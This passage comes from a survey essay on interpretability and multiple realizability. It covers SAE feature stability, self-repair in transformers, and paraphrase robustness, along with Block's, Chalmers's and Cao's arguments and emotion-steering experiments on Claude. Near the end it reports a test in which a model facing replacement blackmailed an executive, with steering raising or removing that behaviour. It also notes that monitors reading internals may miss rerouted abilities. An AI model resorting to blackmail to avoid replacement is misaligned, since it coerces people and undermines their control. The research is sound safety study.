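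Li used the layer error to predict which pairs would pass at the output. It was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while a rule based on the cosines of the encoder and decoder directions was wrong for 57 to 86. At layer 6 of DINOv2, where an edit passes through six more layers, the layer error also takes about a hundredth of the compute that the output error does. But for one pair, the later layers enlarged a fairly small layer error of 0.178 into an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on a fresh set of images. Li began with eight suspicious pairs and confirmed only this one, so such cases seem to be rare.

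The two features in a pair that passes are alike in one respect: removing either one has a similar effect on the output for ordinary photographs. Li also wanted to know whether such features have the same meaning, but could not compare their meanings because more than nine in ten did not correspond to any labeled type of object.

### A fault, a choice or a real difference

Unstable features are not a case of multiple realization, because both SAEs describe the same network. The network's states don't depend on which SAE someone trains. Only the descriptions differ, which could happen for several reasons.

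One is that the SAE is a faulty tool. Paulo and Belrose blame the training objective, which has many solutions that no small adjustment can improve. It fits this explanation that the number of unstable features depends on the design of the SAE, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for GPT-2:

| SAE design | Features active at once | Variance explained | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83% | 0.3% |
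| TopK | 64 | 89% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 3.4% |

The most stable design also explains the least, so it may be stable partly because it leaves out whatever can easily be described in more than one way. As training continued, the share of unstable features in the TopK design fell and then leveled off at about 8%, even after ten billion tokens.

That remainder looks more like a choice of basis, as in the example of the plane, where neither set of three directions is wrong. If so, we might expect to rebuild a feature of one SAE from several features of another. Li tried this by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to the first feature's contribution. It hardly ever worked for pairs that were weakly matched to begin with, and at most 11 of them passed in any setting.

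This counts against the simplest version of the idea but doesn't refute it. At a point in the plane's 60° direction, only one of the second SAE's features is active, and no multiple of it points toward 0°. So no fixed combination of the second SAE's features can replace the first SAE's feature at 0°, although the two SAEs describe the plane equally well. Li's result does show that a shared space does little to help someone remove one particular feature.

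Networks may also represent far more properties than an SAE has room for, and each SAE may find a different selection. The feature for country names in court citations suggests this. But a description that fits a feature well is weak evidence that the feature is real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, some features still scored highly on how well a description fitted them, though hardly any features were stable.

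Each of the three explanations probably applies to some features, and the basis explanation seems the most likely for many features that survive long training. No test yet shows which explanation is right for a given feature.

This makes it harder to test universality for features that come from SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues mention earlier work by Lan and others, who found that SAE features span similar spaces even across different language models. To compare individual features, we would need to know how often features match between SAEs trained on the same network. Suppose that 40% of the features in two different networks matched, by some suitable measure, but two SAEs trained on just one of the networks matched on only 42%. Nearly all of the mismatch between the networks might then come from the SAEs, so it would be weak evidence against universality. Anyone who compares features across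 networks should therefore train at least two SAEs on each.

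## What it shows when a feature or behavior survives perturbation

Two SAEs can disagree about a network that hasn't changed at all. Researchers also disturb the network itself, or its input, and treat whatever survives as a sign of a stable internal state. But several different things can survive:

- The output can stay the same when someone nudges the activations.
- A behavior can continue after someone removes a component that normally contributes to it.
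- A feature can stay active when someone rewords the input or changes the settings of the SAE.

Success in one of these tests doesn't imply success in another. GPT-2 can still name the right person after losing three important attention heads, yet replacing one word with a synonym can change nearly half of the main features in an SAE's output.

### Nudging the activations

In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported "activation plateaus" in GPT-2. When they moved an activation a little, the output hardly changed, but when they moved it further, the output changed quickly.

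Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied these plateaus by blending two prompts. If the prompts produce activations $A$ and $B$ after the first layer, the blend is

$$A + \alpha(B - A), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

Janiak and colleagues put the blend in place of $A$, ran the remaining layers and measured how far the output had moved. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the output stayed almost constant, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. They concluded that activation space contains stable regions where the output barely changes. Networks with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries grew sharper with training and in larger models. A blend typically crossed one boundary on its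 way from $A$ to $B$, while hundreds or thousands of gates inside the network switched sign, so one region contains many states that differ in detail.

Their evidence about which prompts share a region is weaker. When the prompts had similar meanings ("a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust"), the curve was close to a straight line, which they took to mean that both prompts were in the same region. But untrained networks also gave nearly straight lines, and in that case they concluded that there were no regions. They divided each curve by its final value, so its shape doesn't show how large the total change was.

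A plateau could also be evidence about features. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature adds some noise along the others. A network that computes with such features has to suppress this noise without suppressing the features, so it should tolerate less disturbance along a feature's direction than along other directions.

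Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated an activation $\mathbf{a}$ by an angle $\alpha$ toward a chosen direction while keeping its length constant, so that only the direction could matter:

$$\mathbf{a}(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,\mathbf{a} + \sin(\alpha)\,\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\mathbf{u} .$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the part of the chosen direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{a}$, scaled to length one. They made the change at layer 2, measured its effect near the end of the network, and recorded the angle at which the effect passed a threshold. Their main candidates for features were average differences between matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

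Some directions will have more effect than others in almost any network, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also compared each pair of directions with mixtures of the two. Suppose that the directions break the plateau at angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ when used alone, and that a mixture in proportions $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ breaks it at $\alpha$. They found the exponent $p$ that best fits

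$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1 .$$

If $p$ is 2, mixtures work as well as the pure directions, after allowing for how sensitive each direction is. If $p$ is greater than 2, a mixture needs a larger rotation, so the network treats the pure directions as special. In the language model Gemma-2-9B, the averages were:

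| Type of direction | Mean $p$ |
|---|---|
| Differences between matched sentences | 2.42 |
| SAE features | 2.28 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

The result for matched sentences held in five other models. As the researchers rotated those directions toward random ones, $p$ fell steadily to 2.

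The effect is small, though. If two directions break the plateau at the same angle, the formula implies that an even mixture of them breaks it when $\sin\alpha$ is $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large. For $p = 2.3$, the median for matched sentences, that is an increase of only about 5%. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that their directions only approximate the true features. In a small artificial network where they knew the features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, but it dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they used directions whose cosine similarity to the true features was about 0.8.

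They also concede that plateaus might not be error correction. For example, a network might pull any unusual activation back toward the usual ones. And in preliminary experiments, a search for directions with a high $p$ turned up some that didn't otherwise behave like features. So a high $p$ may be necessary for a feature but doesn't seem sufficient.

Random directions have plateaus too, so a plateau on its own says nothing about features. The evidence comes from where the plateau gives way.

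### Removing a component

One might expect the removal of an important component to do at least as much damage as the loss of its own contribution, since later components may depend on it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that it usually does less. They gave Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind, 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured two things:

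- The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the predicted word. (A logit is the score from which a network computes a word's probability.)
- The total effect is how much the logit changes when someone replaces the layer's output with its output on other prompts and lets the rest of the network respond.

For most layers, the direct effect on the logit was larger than the effect of removing the layer, because later layers compensated for the loss. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late layers that normally lower the logit of the predicted word lowered it less. These responses were strongest when a middle layer was removed. They restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that had added 1 to the logit would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

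Researchers call this self-repair. Chinchilla 7B shows it even though DeepMind trained the model without dropout, a method that switches off parts of a network at random during training. This counts against an earlier explanation that networks learn self-repair from dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would make robustness useful.

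A small total effect is therefore hard to interpret, which they illustrate with a simple model. Suppose a component adds 3 to an output. In one version, a later component subtracts whatever the first one adds, so the output is 0 with or without the first component. In the other, the later component does nothing unless the first one fails, in which case it supplies the missing 3, so the output is 3 either way. The first component has no total effect in either version, although it produces none of the output in the first version and all of it in the second. A component connected to nothing would also have no total effect.

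### Removing several components together

Imagine a network with three components, a, b and c, all switched on. It answers "yes" if a or b is on, and c has no effect. Removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so all three look idle. Removing a and b together changes the answer to "no", while removing c with either of the others doesn't. We can measure this with an interaction term,

$$I_{ab} = \delta_{ab} - \delta_a - \delta_b ,$$

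where $\delta$ is the effect of removing the components in the subscript. If we count a change of answer as 1, then $I_{ab}$ is 1, and the interaction of c with either of the others is 0.

Something similar happens in GPT-2 small when it has to name the person who receives an object. Three attention heads normally supply much of the signal for the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names is normally 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

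Researchers originally found the eight backup heads by guessing what they did and trying combinations, which would take far too long in a large network. Even GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. To avoid this search, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head from the intact network, measure it again after removing the three main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time. The best method that uses only the intact network reaches 67%, and the paper proves that no such method can distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. When the researchers first removed three other heads that caused a similar amount of damage, instead of the three main heads, the ranking was no better than chance.

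Activation patching has the same weakness as removal. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that copying an activation from a different prompt into a normal run measures the component's own effect combined with its interaction with the rest of the network. For the backup heads, the interaction is negative and hides their contribution. Copying from the normal run into the run on the different prompt removes the interaction, but misses heads that matter only when certain other heads are active. On the task of naming the recipient, the two methods' rankings of the heads in GPT-2 medium had a correlation of only 0.15. The methods agree much better when the two prompts differ by a single word.

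Redundancy can occur without self-repair. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how models answer questions about images that conflict with what the models learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those examples, removing any single head did not change the answer. Removing single heads still weakened the model's preference for its original answer, so a test that recorded only the final answer would have missed their contributions. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

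### Larger models repair less

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that larger Pythia models repaired themselves less well than smaller ones, even though larger networks have more spare parts. The task was again naming the recipient. They removed heads that retrieve the right name until each model had lost roughly the same direct contribution, about 0.8 logits. They then repeated the removal while holding the compensating heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond.

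| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the right name's lead | Fall with compensation blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The negative number means the small model became slightly more confident in the right name than before. The large model lost most of what the researchers had taken away, although it did even worse when they blocked the compensation.

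Much of the difference comes from heads that lower the score of whatever word the model is about to predict. When the retrieving heads are gone, these heads have less to suppress, so the right name's score recovers. They lower the name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model has much less to recover. Gupta and colleagues studied only one task, so larger models may still repair other abilities well.

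Rounding off the weights of ten retrieving heads in the small model, as engineers do to save memory, reduced the heads' direct contribution by 1.70 logits but the output by only 0.54. A benchmark measures only the output, so it would not have revealed most of the damage to the heads.

### Backups and counterweights

Names like "backup head" suggest that a spare part switches on when the main one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They asked four language models from different families to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers did not simply delete this core signal but varied its strength, $\lambda$, from its normal value (+1) through neutral (0) to the value it would have for the opposite verdict (−1). They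 then measured what each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict, and found that it roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

Of 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A spare part that became active only after a failure would give a flat line and then a rise. Components with negative slopes, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, oppose the core signal all the time and oppose it less when it weakens. Lines fitted to the contributions at +1, 0 and −1 predicted those at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

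If a behavior survives the removal of a component because another component that counteracted it became less active, we haven't found a second realizer of the missing component's function. Similarly, if someone removes a heater and the air conditioner then runs less, the room may stay about as warm, but the air conditioner hasn't become a second way of heating it. A backup that did the same job in its own way would be a better example of what neuroscientists call degeneracy.

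The straight lines don't establish how all self-repair works, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs were obviously connected to words like "true" and "false", and they tested only one task in those four models. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the recipient task also behaved as counterweights. Gong and colleagues describe the backups on that task as dormant, but their method measures only how much a head's importance grows, which fits either account.

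A network's layers also seem to counteract each other when nobody has interfered. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the running total that passes through a language model. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had just added, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. Strengthening the earlier layer's contribution increased the reversal roughly in proportion. When the researchers removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added part of it back.

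This pattern can't explain self-repair in GPT-2, one of the two families where it was absent. Where it does occur, it creates a problem for anyone who reads features from a single layer. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but haven't directly tested, that a layer may produce several features and the next layer may remove the unsuitable ones. If so, an SAE trained on one layer wouldn't show which features the next layer will remove.

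### Rewording the input

If a feature represents a meaning, paraphrasing the text should usually leave it active. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on a paraphrase, given that it was active on the original text. They used TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features, and applied most of them to layer 8 of GPT-2.

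Common features almost always survived. Rare ones, active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, survived 65% of the time in a small SAE and 58.5% in one with four times as many features and a larger $k$. When the researchers varied the two separately, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average survival rate of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, while the number of features made little difference. A larger $k$ also made reconstructions more accurate, so someone who chose an SAE for its accuracy would pick the setting in which rare features survived less often.

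The cause seems to be the cutoff. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the three highest scores are 4.00, 2.01 and 2.00. If a paraphrase lowers the second score to 1.99, the third feature replaces the second, although almost nothing has changed inside the network. With the largest SAE and $k = 128$, the scores just above and just below the cutoff differed by less than 0.01 in 54% of cases. Active features closest to the cutoff disappeared 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. Huang and colleagues recovered almost nine percentage points by training the SAE to keep the order of these close competitors stable. They note that some rare features may represent the wording itself, and those *should* disappear when the wording changes.

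Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for more than features that are stable on average. In their example, replacing a word with a synonym in a sentence about culturing a pathogen changed its main features to ones about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would have refused the original request and allowed the reworded one. The researchers compared the 20 strongest features before and after a change by dividing the number of features the two lists share by the number that appear in either, so two lists with ten features in common score 10/30, or 0.33.

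For SAEs on GPT-2, the average score was 0.37 (about eleven shared features) after one synonym substitution and 0.13 (fewer than five) after a complete paraphrase. The averages for Gemma 2 2B were higher, at 0.78 and 0.54.

Testing more paraphrases can reveal worse cases but can't rule them out. Ladner and Althoff therefore also enclosed the activations for many paraphrases in a continuous region and proved limits on what the SAE could do anywhere inside it. For one layer of GPT-2, they could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would remain. The true number may be higher, because the region also contains points that no sentence produces.

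But these results are partly due to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the single-synonym changes. If the network's state changes, a faithful description of it should change too.

### Why survival is not enough

A network's output survives any change to an idle component, but such a change doesn't produce a second realizer, just as repainting a corkscrew doesn't. To show that different activations realize one state, a researcher needs both results that conditional irrelevance requires. Changing the details while keeping the state fixed must not change the effect, and changing the state must change it. In the network that answers "yes" if a or b is on, the state "at least one of a and b is on" passes both tests. Its three realizers (a alone, b alone, or both) all lead to "yes", and switching off both components gives "no". The state "c is on", where c is an idle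 component, fails the second test because switching c off doesn't change the answer.

Ladner and Althoff imagine an SAE that outputs the same features for every input. Those features would survive any paraphrase but tell us nothing about the network. A useful feature has to disappear when the relevant meaning does, and to say that the network uses it, we also need to know that changing it changes what the network does. The paraphrase experiments don't test this last condition, because they change the input and read the SAE without intervening on the feature.

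Stable regions meet both conditions by definition, because researchers define them as regions where activations lead to similar outputs and where crossing a boundary changes the output. Calling two activations the same state because they lie in one region therefore only repeats that they lead to similar outputs. The claim would be more interesting if activations in the same region also responded alike to some further test, such as a different continuation of the text.

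The best removal experiments provide both results. Gupta and colleagues showed that in Pythia 410M the right name keeps its full lead after some of the heads supporting it are removed, but that the lead shrinks when the other heads can't respond to the removal. This is good evidence that several components together sustain the lead, but showing that each of them carries the same information would require patching between them.

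A behavior can also survive further training while the mechanism behind it changes. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained two copies of GPT-2 small, one on ordinary inputs and one on deliberately disturbed inputs. Both still named the recipient correctly more than 99% of the time. Reproducing 90% of the behavior took a circuit of about 4,000 connections in the ordinary copy and about 1,000 in the other. Reproducing only 70% took fewer connections in the ordinary copy than in the other. Nearly equal accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how the two copies produced their answers.

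### A limit on mechanistic explanation?

Self-repair also suggests a more pessimistic argument, which applies multiple realizability to neural networks in general:

1. A mechanistic explanation breaks a network into causal parts and uses them to account for its behavior.
2. Researchers identify the parts by intervening on them.
3. A network can produce the same behavior through many different activations and pathways, and may use a different pathway when someone intervenes.
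4. So knowing the parts will often fail to tell us how the network will behave, and better tools will not fully solve the problem.

If this is right, it matters most to people who hope to make AI systems safe by understanding their parts. Other evidence also supports it, since networks can keep a behavior while the activations a monitor reads change considerably.

The best reply is that the other pathways are also parts of the network. Researchers discovered self-repair by intervening, and they have since located the components responsible, predicted how strongly they respond and stopped them from responding. A description of an airplane that left out its backup hydraulics would be incomplete, but we could complete it by adding them. The third premise is therefore a good objection to explanations that name only one component, but it doesn't show that a fuller explanation is impossible.

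Having many realizers can even make a behavior easier to explain. In the network with a, b and c, someone who knows only whether at least one of a and b is on can predict every answer, without knowing which. Fodor thought that economics could ignore what money is made of for a similar reason. A description like "a or b" is hard to find in a real network, where nobody knows in advance which components belong on the list.

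The pessimistic argument is still partly right here. Gong and colleagues need to know the main components before they can look for backups, and they had the advantage of working on a circuit that people have studied for years. In the 12-billion-weight Pythia model, Gupta and colleagues needed 34 heads to cover 90% of the positive response to a single kind of damage, compared with one head in the 1-billion-weight model. Finding some backups doesn't show that there are no others. If someone removes every known component behind a dangerous ability and the ability disappears in tests, another input might still bring it back by a route the tests didn't cover.

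## Whether a machine and an animal could share a mental state

A language model and an octopus differ far more than two networks that differ only in their random seeds. Nobody can patch activations between the model and the octopus, so behavior is the easiest thing to compare. Block argued that even a perfect match in behavior would not be enough to show that two systems share a mental state.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can hold any typed conversation lasting up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

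The machine can respond sensibly to anything, including remarks that nobody ever makes to it, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because it only repeats what its programmers thought of. Similarly, someone could play two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and the brilliant games would be no evidence of that person's ability.

Nobody could build this machine. Block guessed that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied to this objection that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, so he needed only a coherent description of an unintelligent machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the fault lies in the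 machine's linguistic behavior rather than its inner processes. This is difficult to defend because Block stipulates that the machine answers everything sensibly.

His conclusion rules out one kind of inner process but doesn't require all intelligent creatures to think alike. Martians might translate sentences into logical notation before reasoning, while humans reason in English, and both could be intelligent. So whether a system is intelligent depends partly on what happens inside it, and the dispute is over how much of that matters.

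### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that conscious experience depends only on functional organization. We describe a system's organization by listing its components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on the inputs. Chalmers held that two systems with the same organization, in corresponding states, have the same experiences, as long as the description is fine enough to settle how the systems would behave. The argument begins by supposing the opposite:

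1. Suppose that a silicon copy of you has your organization but experiences nothing.
2. Surgeons could turn you into such a copy by replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbors exactly as the neurons did. Your organization would never change.
3. Somewhere along the way, your experiences would have to vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
4. If they vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron could remove a whole field of experience, and no known fundamental law has jumps like that.
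5. If they faded, there would be someone halfway, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Where you have a throbbing headache, Joe has only the mildest twinge, but he says and believes that his head is throbbing.
6. Joe is as rational as you are, and it is very implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experiences.
7. So the silicon copy very probably has experiences.

A second version of the argument concerns which experiences the copy has. If the copy sees blue where you see red, two systems in the series must have noticeably different experiences even though they differ in at most a tenth of their parts. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth beside your own, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch would change your experience from red to blue, but you would not notice any change. Chalmers found this even harder to believe than the case of Joe.

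John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which a patient realizes that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the brain could hold the patient's new beliefs, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before. This reply seems right, at least if beliefs depend on processes in the brain.

The fourth step is less secure. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Sebastián and Martínez (2024) urge caution about assuming that abrupt changes need abrupt causes. For example, if you slowly press the ends of a ruler together, it stays straight and then suddenly bows. Chalmers replies to such cases that the ruler still passes through intermediate shapes, so there would likewise be intermediate experiences. But if they all occurred while one neuron was being replaced, Joe might never have any of them for long.

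The sixth step is the most doubtful. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, considers a case where the signals reaching the front of the brain stay exactly the same, and sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real change in experience. The surgeons preserved the organization that produces Joe's beliefs about his headache, so he would have those beliefs whether or not the headache had faded, and they can't be evidence that it hasn't. Chalmers offered the argument to make its conclusion plausible, not to prove it, and it would certainly be odd if people's judgments about their experience could differ so completely from the experience itself.

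### One computation with two causal structures

According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a single whole, so performing the right computation is not enough. The theory's measure of this integration, Φ, is zero for any system that can be divided into two parts, one of which does not affect the other.

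We can see how this separates consciousness from computation by comparing two tiny machines. Each has two parts that can be 0 or 1, and a prime marks the value at the next step. In the first machine, each part copies the other:

$$A' = B, \qquad B' = A .$$

In the second, one part stays as it is, and the other becomes 1 if exactly one of the two parts was 1:

$$u' = u, \qquad v' = u \oplus v .$$

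If we read $u$ as "A and B differ" and $v$ as the value of A, the machines match at every step. For example, when the first goes from $A=1, B=0$ to $A=0, B=1$, the second goes from $u=1, v=1$ to $u=1, v=0$. But in the first machine each part affects the other, while in the second $v$ never affects $u$, so only the first pair has any integrated information.

A program that simulated a brain could likewise match it state for state while running on a processor with a very different physical structure. Defenders of the theory expect such a computer to have little or no consciousness, but they think a chip whose physical connections copied the brain's might be conscious. They could therefore accept Chalmers's surgery if the chips were connected as the neurons had been. But they would disagree when Chalmers extends the argument to a single clerk who keeps a written record of every neuron's state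 and updates it by hand.

Chalmers could reply that the two small machines don't have the same organization, because their components depend on one another in different ways. He would be right, and the remaining disagreement would be over whether written records or places in a computer's memory count as components. The theory also implies that a simulated person would believe it had a headache and be wrong. Chalmers thought this less strange than Joe's mistake, because in a system with no experience "there is nobody in there to be wrong".

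### How much a neuron does

Chalmers's principle doesn't imply that a silicon copy is possible. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle would still be true if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia (the brain's other main cells) and similar materials to have the necessary organization. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a brain's function restricts what it can be made of in roughly this way.

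The chip in the second step has to do everything the neuron did that matters to the rest of the brain. If neurons only fired or stayed silent, many materials might be suitable. But Cao draws on forty years of neuroscience to show that they do much more:

- Neurons change themselves as they work, which alters how they respond later.
- Nitric oxide spreads from blood vessels to nerve fibers and affects their signals.
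- Astrocytes, a type of glia, help regulate the connections between neurons. In fruit flies they directly control some behavior, such as the startle response.
- ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals, so the brain's power supply is part of its communication system.

Substitutes for these chemicals would have side effects. For example, neurons have receptors for both adenosine and guanosine, but the effects of the two only partly overlap. A chip also could not easily calculate what the chemistry would have done, because simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, and a brain has to respond on time.

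Cao concludes that Putnam's bet on multiple realizability was much riskier than it looked. A function can rule out materials with a certain property even when that property is irrelevant to the function. For example, the brain's pinkish-gray color plays no part in what it does, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does, so a green duplicate may be physically impossible. Cao similarly holds that Block's machine could not have the right organization in our world.

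The argument applies to the whole range of mental states in a normal animal. Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about whether other materials could provide very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because those abilities depend on fewer of the brain's properties. It is hard to know how many alternatives the constraints leave. Aizawa points out that one difference between wires can compensate for another, and the same might be true of artificial neurons.

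A functionalist can respond by describing pain's function in less detail. Pain might be the state that injury causes and that leads to distress, avoidance and learning, whatever the underlying mechanism. On this account, nitric oxide is part of what realizes pain in humans, and a robot could be in pain without it.

Defining pain by a coarser function is reasonable, but it means giving up Chalmers's argument, which covers only systems that match closely enough to behave alike. A robot that avoids damage and learns from it may match us much less closely. Leaving out details also means we can predict less. If human chemistry isn't part of what pain is, a discovery about how aspirin relieves pain gives us no reason to expect anything similar in the robot. A coarse enough function will also include Block's machine, so the functionalist needs a better reason to stop sooner than wanting to include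 robots.

Cao would rather keep the detailed function and accept that few systems realize it. On this view, a functionalist might agree with an identity theorist about which creatures have minds, but for a different reason.

### Deep networks and levels of description

In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) call deep neural networks the most plausible artificial realizers so far of sophisticated abilities such as recognizing speech and processing language, but they say it would take more work to show this conclusively for any one ability. Their view is compatible with much of Cao's because they discuss particular abilities rather than whole minds.

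They use the example against Bechtel and Mundale, who wanted to describe brain areas coarsely enough that different species would share them. If "prefrontal cortex" also covered part of an artificial network, the term would mean little more than "whatever handles planning and control". The identity theorist could then identify a mental function with activity in the prefrontal cortex, but the prefrontal cortex would itself be a functional kind with many realizers, which would favor Putnam's position.

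McGrath and Russin also argue that studying realizers is still relevant even if mental states are multiply realizable. People can play chess with coconuts, so a pawn's shape isn't part of what makes it a pawn. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game could learn a lot from seeing that all the pieces in the front row look alike. Similarly, if a language model turns out to build grammatical structure internally, linguists might learn something about grammar from how the model does it. Fodor and Pylyshyn, by contrast, argued in 1988 that neural networks were at best "mere" implementations, which psychologists could ignore.

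*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025) gives another reason to look at hardware. An algorithm can run only on an architecture that can process its representations, and the architecture depends on the hardware. Piccinini argues that what we know about neurons rules out Fodor's theory that thinking is digital computation over language-like symbols. If he is right, a digital computer that worked as Fodor described could reach the same conclusions as a person using a different algorithm.

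Chandaria and colleagues extend Marr's scheme to five levels and sort theories of consciousness by which level each treats as critical. The levels are behavior, computation, a system's own causal structure, the organization of a living body, and the relation between an organism and its environment. If a theory requires a certain material, they treat that requirement as a limit on what can realize the levels, not as a sixth level.

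They then calculate an overall probability that a system is capable of consciousness by averaging across levels, weighting each by how likely it is to be the critical one. Suppose, for illustration, that a language model has a 60% chance of being conscious if computation is critical and a 2% chance if a living body is. Someone who thinks these levels equally likely to be critical gets $0.5(0.6) + 0.5(0.02) = 0.31$. Someone who gives computation a 10% chance of being critical and a living body a 90% chance gets $0.1(0.6) + 0.9(0.02) = 0.078$, although both people accept the same 60% and 2% figures for the model.

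In the framework's illustrations, the result for current language models ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how someone weights the levels and interprets the evidence. These figures are meant only to show how sensitive the answer is to assumptions. The framework doesn't identify which level is critical, but it shows that people who disagree about AI consciousness may still agree about what the systems do.

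### Changing an emotion-like state in a language model

Researchers can now test a candidate state at the level of computation by changing it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions. To find a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user reported taking Tylenol, the "afraid" direction became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels and the rest of the message stayed the same.

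They then steered the model, which means adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it runs. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. Steering toward "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering toward "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons with an equally rated rival would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" steering and about 15% with "hostile" steering.

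In another test, the model played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that an early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of cases. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model toward desperation and away from calm raised this rate to 72%, and steering it the opposite way lowered it to 0%.

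Goldenberg and Gross think these results cover only part of what emotions do. Human fear involves interpreting a situation as dangerous, and the Tylenol example is some evidence of that in the model. But fear also narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while. The experiments they discuss measured the model's output, not these other effects. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves found that the directions follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, and found no lasting state of the assistant in them.

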